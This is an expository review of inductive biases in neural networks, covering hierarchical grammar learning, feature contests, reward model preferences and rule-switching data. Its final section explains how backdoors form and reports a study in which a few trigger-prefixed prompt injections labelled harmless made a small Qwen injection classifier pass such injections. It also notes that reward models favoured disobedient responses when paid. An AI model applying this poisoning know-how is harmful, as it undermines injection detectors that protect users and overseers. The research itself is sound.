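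Only one network learned the hierarchical rule in both tasks. Its computations followed the correct *parse tree* of each sentence, a diagram of how the words group into phrases, both when it processed the input and when it produced the output. It produced 69% of the test questions perfectly, while every other network was close to zero. The same architecture learned the first-auxiliary rule when the data required it, so the tree did not force this result. An ordinary GRU did not gain a hierarchical bias when the tree was marked with brackets in the sentences, and the tree network lost its bias when it received the wrong trees.

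McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require built-in syntactic structure. But the successful network also received the correct parse of every sentence, which is much of what a child has to work out.

DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, removed that help. They gave transformers a *stack*, a memory that releases the most recently stored item first. Many parsing programs use one to keep track of unfinished phrases. Their best version could weigh many parses at once. It gave the complete hierarchical question an average probability of 32%, compared with 0.5% for a plain transformer. But on a version of the tense task, it still slightly favored agreement with the nearest noun.

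The plain transformer's results also depended heavily on how they were scored. It gave the correct first word a probability of 64%, but among complete questions it favoured the linear version, at 11%.

### Predicting the statement as well as the question

Early research suggested that transformers had a linear bias, but in 2023 Murty and colleagues found that transformers could learn the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training data. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced the conflicting results to the training objective, which is what the network is trained to predict. The earlier transformers learned to produce an output from a given input, while Murty's learned language modelling, predicting every word from the words before it, including the words of the original statement.

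Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, usually with five seeds each. Only language modelling led to strong hierarchical generalisation on all of them. On English questions, networks trained with it got the first word right 76% of the time on average. The best average for any other objective was 60%, from a deeper network that also predicted one word at a time but was scored only on the question. Three of that network's five seeds generalised perfectly, so learning to predict the statement as well helps hierarchical generalisation but is not necessary for it.

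#### Both rules in one network

The networks that learned the hierarchical rule may still have kept the linear one. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained transformer that got 30% of the test questions right and searched for groups of *attention heads*, the separate units that make up its attention mechanism, by switching other heads off without changing any weights. With only one group left on, the the network got every test question right. With only another left on, it got every test question wrong but every ordinary question right, as a network following the first-auxiliary rule would.

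The search used a small part of the test set, so it could have created the rules instead of finding them. This is less likely because the same search in networks with random weights found nothing better than chance. But the search could still have assembled a rule from parts that the full network does not use together.

The two groups coexisted throughout training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule. The linear group disappeared when the researchers added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. The search found neither group in networks with one head per layer, although these networks generalised well.

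#### Which grammar is simpler?

To explain the preference, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars that could have generated the training sentences. They used a simpler task in which the network only has to make verbs agree with nouns. Bayes' rule scores each grammar *G* on the data *D*:

log *P*(*G* | *D*) = log *P*(*G*) + log *P*(*D* | *G*) + constant

The first term is the prior, which falls as a grammar takes more symbols and rules to write, so a simpler grammar here means a shorter one. The second term measures how well the grammar fits the data.

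The hierarchical grammar builds phrases out of smaller phrases. The linear one builds a sentence from left to right and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. Two extreme grammars serve as comparisons. One lists every sentence pattern in the data, and the other lets any type of word follow any other. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 patterns | Fit | Total | Prior, 12 patterns | Fit | Total |
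|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

With 120 sentence patterns, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one but needs many more rules, because it cannot reuse a phrase in different places. With only 12 patterns, reuse saves few rules, and the crudest grammar scores best. Variety in the data can therefore make the hierarchical rule the simpler choice.

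The results held for 49 settings of the prior. Ahuja and colleagues report that transformers tended to generalise hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar scored better than the linear one. But the researchers wrote the grammars in this prior by hand, and nobody measured the prior from random weights, as researchers did for the Boolean functions. The comparison therefore shows that a hierarchical preference would be reasonable, but not that networks arrive at it in this way.

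### The statements that the network only copies

The copied statements determine which rule a transformer applies to questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the ambiguous questions the same and changed only these statements. In a *centre-embedded* sentence, such as "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. In a *right-branching* sentence, such as "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause comes at the end.

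Without centre-embedded statements, none of the networks trained from 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it. In both cases they handled ordinary questions perfectly.

Qin and colleagues attribute this to the information a network needs to predict the next word. In right-branching sentences, the verb usually follows its subject closely, so nearby words are enough. In "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", the network can predict "does" instead of "do" only by linking it to "walrus" across the clause "who doesn't sing". This may also be why language modelling helps, since a network that only has to copy a given statement can reproduce "does" without identifying its subject.

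The tense task gave a similar result. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most seeds did no better than chance on the test. As the share rose to 50%, most came to follow the hierarchical rule.

#### Why seeds disagree

Mixing the two kinds of statement made the results unpredictable. Qin and colleagues trained networks with 50 random seeds on each of five mixtures and tested them every 2,000 steps. In some runs, accuracy on the test questions kept rising and falling, although accuracy on ordinary questions was stable. The runs that settled ended near 100% or 0%. With 10% right-branching statements, both outcomes occurred, so the average accuracy over seeds could be a value that hardly any single network had.

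Variety mattered as well as complexity. Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 centre-embedded statements but varied the number of different parse trees among them:

| Different parse trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the hierarchical rule works only on familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable, with different results for different seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable, and the hierarchical rule works on new structures |

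Training on data that favoured the linear rule produced the same three stages, ending in the linear rule. It thus seems that variety in the data makes a network settle on a general rule, and that the kind of sentence determines which one.

These results weaken the argument that grammar must be innate because evidence for the correct rule is rare. No training question distinguished the two rules, but other sentences gave many networks enough indirect evidence to choose the hierarchical one. The linguist David Lightfoot similarly proposed in 1989 that children can learn a rule from simple examples if they hear sufficiently rich sentences elsewhere.

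### A preference learned in pretraining

Pretraining can also give networks indirect evidence before they are trained on the task. Mueller and Linzen pretrained transformers on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on the ambiguous questions. After 5 million words of speech to children, a network chose the main auxiliary 73% of the time. The same architecture reached 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia and 67% after 100 million words of general web text. With the speech added to the web text, accuracy fell slightly to 60%.

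Simpler language may make sentence structure easier to learn, because the same words recur in many contexts and more sentences are short and clear. However, in their comparison of speech and Wikipedia, Mueller and Linzen pretrained each network only once and repeated only the fine-tuning, so part of the gap could be due to chance. They also found that, for the same increase in the number of weights, accuracy on complete questions rose roughly three to five times as steeply with extra layers as with extra width.

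A network may recognise a grammatical feature without relying on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) distinguished recognition from reliance with 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". Each test sentence had only one of the two features. A score of 1 meant the network always used the grammatical feature, and −1 meant it always used the surface feature.

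Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Even networks with little pretraining could use the grammatical feature when it alone predicted the label. When the surface feature also predicted the label, these networks strongly preferred the surface feature. Only the public version preferred the grammatical feature with some regularity.

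The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the ambiguous examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. Networks with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to switch to that rule, so their preference had been shifting before it showed in the fully ambiguous test.

#### Does the preference carry over to another language?

Pretraining could teach a network that language is hierarchical in general, or only how certain words behave. To test this, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, 2026) pretrained small transformers on one language, then continued training them on English text without sentences that reveal the hierarchical agreement rule. They measured how much including such sentences in the first language helped.

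The gain on artificial test sentences was 5.5 percentage points when the first language was also English, 1.7 for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. The best average was only 61%, where chance is 50%. The researchers also gave every English word fragment a new code in the second stage, which made the vocabulary appear new to the network although the language was the same. The gain from English to English then fell to 0.8 points, so the knowledge these networks carried over was tied largely to particular words. Their main layers stayed frozen in the second stage, and ordinary training might transfer more.

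### Training on as much language as a child hears

Most successes with questions came from networks trained on artificial sentences or large amounts of text. Yang and colleagues instead trained networks on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, roughly the amount children hear by the age of five. They removed every sentence they could identify that directly shows which rule is correct, then made a second version of the data with such sentences restored at their natural rate. The test measured how often the network assigned a higher probability to the correct question in pairs such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the book will leave?"

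| Words of training text | Child-like text, direct evidence removed | Child-like text, direct evidence included | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 million | 54.7% | 53.3% | 59.2% |
| 50 million | 53.8% | 54.1% | 58.7% |
| 100 million | not tested | 51.9% | 60.4% |

These results are for transformers, and chance is 50%. Direct evidence hardly changed the scores, and more text did not improve them. GPT-2, an older language model with a similar design and far more training text, scored 79%, and the recent GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the test.

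Yang and colleagues describe child-like text as the better training material for questions, but the table shows higher accuracy for Wikipedia at every size. The advantage of simple language that Mueller and Linzen found may therefore depend on their method, which also included fine-tuning on thousands of questions.

Questions were unusually hard. Transformers trained on 50 million words without direct evidence scored between 65% and 85% on three other constructions that linguists use in the same argument. Yang and colleagues also tried three built-in biases: early training on nested brackets, attention guided by parse trees, and an initial focus on recent words. All three improved grammar in general, but none consistently helped with these four constructions.

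Results were more encouraging for word order within a phrase. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs", and people learning an invented language tend to choose similar orders even when they haven't heard the modifiers combined in that language. In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) rewrote 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text so that no noun had more than one modifier like "two" or "fluffy". Transformers of three sizes trained on this text still preferred the human-like order in 70% to 76% of 150 test cases.

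One proposed explanation is that learners put the words most strongly associated with a noun closest to it. In the training text, adjectives had the strongest association and words like "this" the weakest, but the strength of association did not predict the networks' preferences. The networks also did not match people in detail, since people show the strongest preference when combining words like "this" with adjectives, the combination for which the networks' preference was weakest.

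### The nativist and the domain-general reading

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend a *domain-general* reading, in which general learning abilities can produce hierarchical rules. They point out that recurrent networks once learned the linear rule for questions, while transformers trained on the same data with a more realistic objective learned the hierarchical one. In their view, a system that learns from strings of words can form an internal hierarchy, just as people do from a stream of sound. They do not think language models replace linguistic theory.

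Several linguists and cognitive scientists disagree. Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models need vast amounts of data and learn probabilities of word strings. In their view, human language is a mental system that generates hierarchical thoughts. Murphy and colleagues argue that the models do not infer grammar as people do. Howitt and Lidz argue that a model's course of learning may differ from a child's even if the final behaviour looks similar.

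The experiments on questions give nativists two better arguments than the general complaint about statistics. First, children reliably learn the hierarchical rule, while networks that differ only in their random seed can learn opposite rules. Second, networks trained on ordinary text stay close to chance when the amount of text matches the amount of language a child hears. The domain-general view has the stronger case about what is possible, because transformers without a built-in grammar sometimes learn the hierarchical rule from questions that also fit the word-order rule. This shows that a learner can acquire the hierarchical rule without a bias specific to language, but not that children do.

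Networks' failure on child-sized text does not show that children have an innate grammar. Children also hear intonation and see what people are talking about, and McCoy and colleagues note that children may be more inclined than networks to apply what they learn from one construction to another. Any of these could explain why children succeed where networks fail, and none is specific to grammar.

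## A tournament between features of text

As Warstadt and colleagues found with grammar, a network may recognise a feature without relying on it. Researchers have tried to predict which features a network will rely on by measuring how easily it can extract each one from its input. In August 2026, one researcher instead ran contests between 37 features of text to test whether a single number for each feature can predict which one a network will use.

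### How easily a network can extract a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, started from a mistake that BERT, a pretrained transformer, makes after fine-tuning. The model treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. This shortcut usually worked in the fine-tuning data, where the first sentence did imply the second in 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap. But BERT's internal activations also carry information about who followed whom, which would have been a better guide.

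Lovering and colleagues distinguish a *target* feature, which always determines the label, from a *spurious* feature, which often occurs with the target. To measure how hard a feature is to extract, they label each example by whether it has the feature and compute the description length of those labels. The target's *relative extractability* is the spurious feature's description length divided by the target's, so it is above 1 when the target is easier to extract.

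They first trained LSTMs on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. Most training sequences had both the target feature and the spurious one, or neither. A varying share had only the spurious feature, and these served as counterexamples to relying on it. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, the networks made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, which took over a thousand times as many bits to detect, the networks still failed even when a large share of the training data were counterexamples.

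Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was agreement between verb and subject, and the spurious feature was an opening word such as "often". For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that led to nearly perfect results. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so targets that were relatively easier to extract tended to need fewer counterexamples. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the models used the target even if the two always occurred together.

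Lovering and colleagues do not claim that the correlation with extractability is causal. They measure extractability by training the whole network to detect the feature, so the predictor and the outcome both depend on how quickly the same network learns the feature through fine-tuning. The correlation is therefore useful for prediction but less informative about why one feature is easier to learn than another.

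The relationship also holds in *reinforcement learning*, where a network learns from scores for its own outputs rather than from correct answers. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for continuing film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had a target feature and in a negative tone otherwise. In three tasks with increasingly hard target features, GPT-2 stopped following the spurious feature only when counterexamples made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. With the hardest target and many counterexamples, its reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features, possibly because it had learned to always write negative reviews.

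### Reward models that favour typical text

A *reward model* is a network that scores responses to instructions, and developers use its scores to train other language models. It learns from pairs of responses in which the better one is marked, and many properties can separate the better response from the worse. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, in 69 combinations.

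Many of the results looked excellent. A version of the language model LLaMA-30B trained to judge answers to Python programming problems chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. But when the instruction asked for a wrong answer, it preferred the response that followed the instruction only 42% of the time. Training directly on such instructions raised this to 95%, so the model could learn the distinction. Reward models also often preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

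The reward models had apparently learned to favour responses that resemble ordinary internet text. Across the 69 tests, LLaMA-30B chose the correct response 66% of the time, but 70% of its choices matched the cruder rule of picking whichever response is more probable under the pretrained model. It could have learned this rule from its training data, where the better response is usually the more probable one. But the rule's accuracy on the training data only weakly predicted how closely the model's later mistakes matched the rule's. Clymer and colleagues tentatively suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful tone, are easier to learn during fine-tuning.

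Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that pretraining affects these preferences in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, on identical data and compared the scores for one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave higher ranks to words about achievement and independence, such as "success", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love". Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 pairs of responses, and a third model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

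Clymer and colleagues also tried methods that leave the network unchanged and read the answer from its activations. The best of these averages the activations for good responses and for bad ones, then uses the difference between the two averages to judge new responses. After adjusting for what the model could achieve, it improved on the cruder rule by 12 percentage points on the 15 hardest tests, compared with 4 for fine-tuning. However, Clymer and colleagues had picked tests on which fine-tuning did badly, which favours any alternative. Even the best method was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15.

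### 1,326 contests

The 2026 tournament compared fine-tuning with reading activations on a much larger set of features, each with two opposite values:

| Type of feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Surface | Contains code or not; full of exact numbers or not |
| Style | Spanish or English; formal or casual; confident or hedged |
| Structure | Tells a story or explains a topic; argues for a view or describes |
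| Content and behaviour | False or accurate; harmful or safe advice; flatters a mistaken user or corrects them |
| Marks added by a program | All capitals; a planted word; letters replaced by numerals ("leetspeak") |

Thirty-seven features form 666 pairs, and the researcher could produce text with all four combinations of values for 663 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately.

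In one contest, class X contained Spanish passages with code, and class Y contained English prose. The test used Spanish prose and English passages with code. Every pair of features also had a second contest with the correlation reversed, in this case English passages with code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests in all. Both features predict the training labels perfectly, so a preference for one must come from something like what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

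The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. In one method, the researcher fine-tuned the whole model to answer "X" or "Y" after reading a passage. In the other, the researcher left the model unchanged and trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to separate the classes using the model's activations averaged over the passage.

### One strength for each feature

To measure how firmly a classifier follows language rather than code, let *L*₁ be the logarithm of the odds that it answers X rather than Y for Spanish prose. Let *L*₂ be the logarithm of the odds that it answers Y rather than X for English code. Both are positive if the classifier goes by language and negative if it goes by code. The result of the contest is their average:

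*D* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂) / 2

For example, if *L*₁ is 6 and *L*₂ is 2, *D* is 4 nats, or odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of language. Averaging also cancels any general leaning towards one label, since a leaning towards X raises *L*₁ and lowers *L*₂ by the same amount.

The researcher then gave each feature a single *strength*, *s*, chosen so that differences in strength match the results as closely as possible:

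*D*(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the result of their game. If language beats code by 5 nats and code beats formality by 3, language should beat formality by 8. Only the differences matter, since adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the predictions.

To test the strengths, the researcher left out one pair of features at a time, recalculated the strengths from the remaining pairs, and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes, compared with the 50% expected if winners were random.

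This is a demanding test for new pairings but not for new features, because each feature in the missing pair had already been compared with dozens of others. Extractability can be measured for each feature on its own, without any comparisons between features. Strength shows that the preferences form a consistent ranking but does not explain it.

The ranking was similar in four other models, which came from three developers and had up to 32 billion weights. In checks on 100 pairs, their probe rankings had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original. For fine-tuning, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.92.

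Changing the training objective made little difference either, at least in smaller experiments with 21 of the features. Reward models followed the same ranking, and so did models trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The researcher also taught models to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. When the features differed clearly in strength, about 90% of the time the models' behaviour on new passages followed the feature that the classifier had used.

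### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For probes, a short calculation predicts both the winner and the consistent ranking. Suppose that a passage's average activations are a baseline *m* plus a separate contribution from each feature:

*h* = *m* + *a***u** + *b***v**

Here *a* is 1 for Spanish and −1 for English, and *b* is 1 for code and −1 for prose. The vector **u** is half the difference in activations between Spanish and English passages, and **v** is half the difference between code and prose.

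The Spanish code passages average *m* + **u** + **v**, and the English prose passages average *m* − **u** − **v**. A simple probe therefore uses the direction **u** + **v**, which leads from one average to the other, and its dividing line passes through *m*. For Spanish prose, *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, so its activations differ from *m* by **u** − **v**. The probe's score is the product of the two:

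(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**) = |**u**|² − |**v**|²

The mixed terms cancel, so the score is the squared length of **u** minus the squared length of **v**. It is positive, meaning that the probe goes by language, whenever **u** is longer than **v**. If their lengths are 3 and 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5. English code gets the opposite score, −5, so the probe goes by language there too. The squared length of a feature's activation difference therefore acts as its strength. Because each feature has a single strength, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are impossible.

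Real activations do not add up this simply, and the calculation is exact only for a probe that compares a passage with the two class averages. But measured activation differences predicted probe strength well, even for odd features such as capitals and leetspeak. Strength also depended on the model layer the probe used. Language was strong in the early and late layers but much weaker in the middle layers, where argumentative structure was among the strongest features.

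The calculation fits fine-tuning less well. A single planted word barely changes the average over a whole passage, so it has little effect on a probe, but fine-tuning can train the attention mechanism to pick it out. Fine-tuning also changes the activations, which the calculation treats as fixed. The strengths from fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average activation differences, and 0.85 with differences measured at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The information that matters is therefore probably what reaches that last token, but the researcher could not establish the cause of the gap between the methods.

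### What changes the winner

A developer who wants the weaker feature to win can name it in the prompt. Adding an instruction such as "classify the passage by how many specific numbers it uses, ignoring everything else" shifted fine-tuning towards the named feature in most cases, even when that feature had been losing. Probes barely changed, although the model read the same instruction before the passage.

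Instructions in a prompt can also change which feature a model uses, without any training. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models prompts with 16 ambiguous examples. When features conflicted, a version trained to follow instructions used features such as length or punctuation in 30.5% of cases on average, and the intended feature, such as sentiment, in the rest. Telling it to use a feature like length or punctuation raised that share to 54.7%, slightly more than replacing some of the ambiguous examples with clear ones did (51.6%). The same instructions slightly lowered the share for a version not trained to follow instructions. Neither instructions nor clear examples overcame very strong preferences, such as that for sentiment over punctuation.

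Counterexamples in the training data work for both fine-tuning and probes. In the tournament, these were passages from the two test combinations, labeled according to the weaker feature. Their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues could not separate the two, because they changed the share while keeping the training set about the same size. The formula in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* suggests why the number might matter, since each counterexample adds bits to the total for the rule based on the stronger feature.

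The number of counterexamples needed to change how a model generalises varies greatly. Clymer and colleagues found that 6 counterexamples among 650 training examples often changed a reward model's generalisation completely. But a reward model trained mostly on examples in which the shorter response was better kept preferring short responses even when 10% of the examples contradicted this pattern. Its training loss fell almost to zero, so it may have memorised the exceptions.

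Real training data contain such correlations too. Tülu3, an open language model, tends to add "i hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part maths problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this habit to one part of the model's training data. When the researchers removed the phrase from all the examples, the model never used it. Adding examples without the phrase changed how often it appeared.

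A more thorough remedy is to train on three of the four combinations. If code is the intended feature, the third could be Spanish prose, labelled Y like the English prose. Language alone then no longer fits the training labels, and the classifier is tested on English code. Across all 663 pairs, adding the third combination usually moved the result 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and the classifier got the fourth combination right in 69% of them. The remedy consistently failed when the strengths differed by more than about 12.7 nats. As in the experiments of Dasgupta and colleagues, three combinations still fit more than one rule, so a classifier can fit them perfectly and get English code wrong.

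Making the weaker feature more extreme helped less. With fine-tuning, it moved the result by 3.7 nats on average and changed the winner in 58% of near-ties. With probes, it moved the result by 0.22 nats on average and changed the winner in one of 663 pairs. In the contest between emotional tone and lying, one test passage claimed in a flat tone that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. Every sentence in it was false, but the classifier still went by tone, with odds of about 270 to 1.

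### Lying and sycophancy near the bottom

Leetspeak and language, which affect nearly every word of a passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, *sycophancy* (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and the writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In most cases where the third combination failed to correct a classifier, the intended feature was a behaviour of this kind.

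Developers want classifiers that detect these behaviours. If every sycophantic response in the training data answers a user who is looking for validation, a classifier could learn to recognise such users rather than sycophancy itself. It would then miss sycophancy towards anyone else.

A model may still be able to detect lying if the feature ranks low, because the contests measure what the model uses when another feature works equally well. Lovering and colleagues found that networks ignored some features in competition that they could learn separately. In the tournament, "lying" meant only that a passage contained false claims. A model has to know the facts to recognise these, while Spanish is visible in every sentence. The need for factual knowledge may partly explain why larger models did better. With fine-tuning, all the safety-related features were stronger in Qwen3.6-27B, a model with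 about 16 times as many weights, although only harmful advice gained much. Naming the feature in the prompt also worked well for all of them at that size, including lying. Probes improved less.

### Where a single strength fails

When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label. The measure *D* does not distinguish this failure from a tie, because *L*₁ and *L*₂ cancel when the answer is constant. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model used.

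Reversing the correlation could also change the winner. When fine-tuned on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, the model learned mood. When fine-tuned on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. Assigning each feature a single strength cannot explain this, because the same feature would win both times. The calculation for probes also predicts no change, because the mixed terms cancel in either arrangement, and almost all the reversals occurred in fine-tuning rather than in probes. They were more common when the two features had similar activation differences, but the researcher found no reliable way to predict them.

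Real datasets often contain more than two correlated features. In a test with six, the fine-tuning and probe results agreed less on which feature won than they did for pairs, and how much less depended on the layer probed. Strengths measured on pairs may therefore be a poor guide to which feature wins among several.

AI agents also wrote much of the code and ran most of the experiments. The researcher designed the experiments and wrote the report, but did not review the code in detail, and reports that the agents often misunderstood instructions. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, most probably because of a problem in how the passages were generated, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

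## Data in which the rule switches, and backdoors

In the tournament, two features competed to predict the same label. A feature can also decide which of two rules gives the label, and a dataset built this way is a *rule-switching dataset*:

label(*x*) = *A*(*x*) if *c*(*x*) = 0
label(*x*) = *B*(*x*) if *c*(*x*) = 1

Here *A* and *B* are the two rules, and *c*(*x*) is 1 if the input *x* contains a certain cue and 0 otherwise. Goodman's "grue" has this form, with the date as the cue. In a *backdoor dataset*, the cue, called the *trigger*, is rare and unrelated to the ordinary task.

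### Four rules that fit the same switch

Suppose a company trains a network to answer emails. The replies in the training set are in English, unless the email contains the word "Bonjour", in which case they are in French. Every training email with "Bonjour" happens to be entirely in French, and all the others are in English. At least four rules fit these data, and they give different replies to new emails:

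| Rule | French email with "Bonjour" | English email with "Bonjour" | French email without "Bonjour" | Spanish email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the intended cue ("Bonjour") | French | French | English | English |
| Switch on a correlated cue (French text) | French | English | French | English |
| One rule for both cases (use the email's language) | French | English | French | Spanish |
| Memorised exceptions (English, except for the stored emails) | English | English | English | English |

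A new French email that contains "Bonjour" only distinguishes memorising from the other three rules. Identifying the cue requires French emails without "Bonjour" or emails in other languages that contain it. The third rule has no switch, so data that switch between rules under one description may follow a single rule under another.

### Why networks learn a rare switch late

If the cue appears in a share *ε* of the training examples, the average loss is

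*L* = (1 − *ε*) × (loss without the cue) + *ε* × (loss with the cue)

so a network that ignores the cue pays only *ε* times its loss on those cases. Suppose there are two labels, and *B* always gives the opposite label to *A*. A network that follows *A* everywhere, with a probability of 0.99, has a loss of −ln 0.99 = 0.01 on each ordinary example and −ln 0.01 = 4.6 on each example with the cue. If half the examples have the cue, they add 2.3 to the average loss, which is far worse than the 0.69 that a network gets by guessing. If 1% of the examples have the cue, they add 0.046, and if 0.1% have it, they add 0.0046.

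Rare examples also have less influence on the weights. With the standard loss for two labels, the size of an example's correction to the network's output equals the probability the network gives to the wrong label. An untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.5. If 1% of examples contain the cue, the ordinary examples contribute an average correction of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 towards *A*, and those with the cue contribute 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 towards *B*. The network therefore learns *A* first.

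Once the network follows *A* with a probability of 0.99, the ordinary examples contribute a correction of only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The examples with the cue, which the network now gets badly wrong, contribute an opposite correction of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the two cancel. From then on, the network can lower its loss only by treating inputs with the cue differently.

This calculation concerns the order of learning, not its result, since all four rules in the table would eventually bring the loss close to zero. It also leaves out how easily the network can detect the cue. The cue appears in about *εN* of the *N* examples a network processes, so a longer training run can make up for a smaller share. This may be why Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a nearly constant number of trigger examples is enough to create a backdoor even in large models. In the tournament, too, the effect of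 counterexamples depended on their number, not their share.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured the effect of the number of backdoor examples while keeping the length of training fixed. The ordinary task was to label prompts as harmless or as *injections*, which are attempts to make an AI system disregard its instructions. Lelle trained a 1.5-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen on 546 ordinary examples plus a few injections that began with a fixed phrase and were labelled "harmless". With 10 of these added injections, the trained model labelled 2% of new injections that began with the phrase as harmless. The figure was 31% with 15, 73% with 20 and 100% with 25. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

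Lelle varied the number of examples but not the training time, so these figures show a threshold in the number of examples, not a delay in learning. But each model went through its data only five or six times, and the loss argument implies that models trained so briefly will often fail to learn a rare switch. The threshold also depends on the model. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights followed the switch 58% of the time after only 5 examples.

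### One exception among sixteen pairs

An arithmetic task shows how a network generalises from a single exception. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (NeurIPS 2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained transformers on rows of numbers. Each row contains an input *x* between 20 and 99, followed by two *anchors*, numbers from 1 to 4 that stand for operations. The other numbers in the row are irrelevant.

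| Anchor | Operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Add 5 |
| 2 | Add 1 |
| 3 | Subtract 2 |
| 4 | Subtract 8 |

The network has to apply the two operations in turn, so 50 followed by the anchors 1 and 2 gives 56. Of the 16 ordered pairs of anchors, 14 follow this rule in training. For the pair (3, 4), the rule gives *x* − 10, but the training label is *x* − 6. The pair (4, 3) never appears in training.

The pair (4, 3) tests which rule the network has learned. If it has learned the four operations and treats (3, 4) as an exception, it turns 50 into 40. If it has learned that a 3 and a 4 in either order mean "subtract 6", it turns 50 into 44. In the terms of the email example, the second network switches rules in response to a broader cue than the training data require.

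The size of the random starting weights determined which of the two answers a transformer gave. Zhang and colleagues drew the weights of a layer with *d* inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation *d*^(−*γ*). For a layer with 100 inputs, *γ* = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and *γ* = 0.7 gives about 0.04. Transformers with small starting weights answered *x* − 10, and those with larger ones answered *x* − 6. With still larger starting weights, deep networks made many errors on new inputs, even when these came with pairs the networks had seen. GPT-2 showed the same trend from *x* − 6 to *x* − 10 as the starting weights shrank.

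For each setting, Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates, took the highest accuracy for each of the two answers, and averaged over three seeds. The results therefore show which answer a setting can produce more than how often it produces it.

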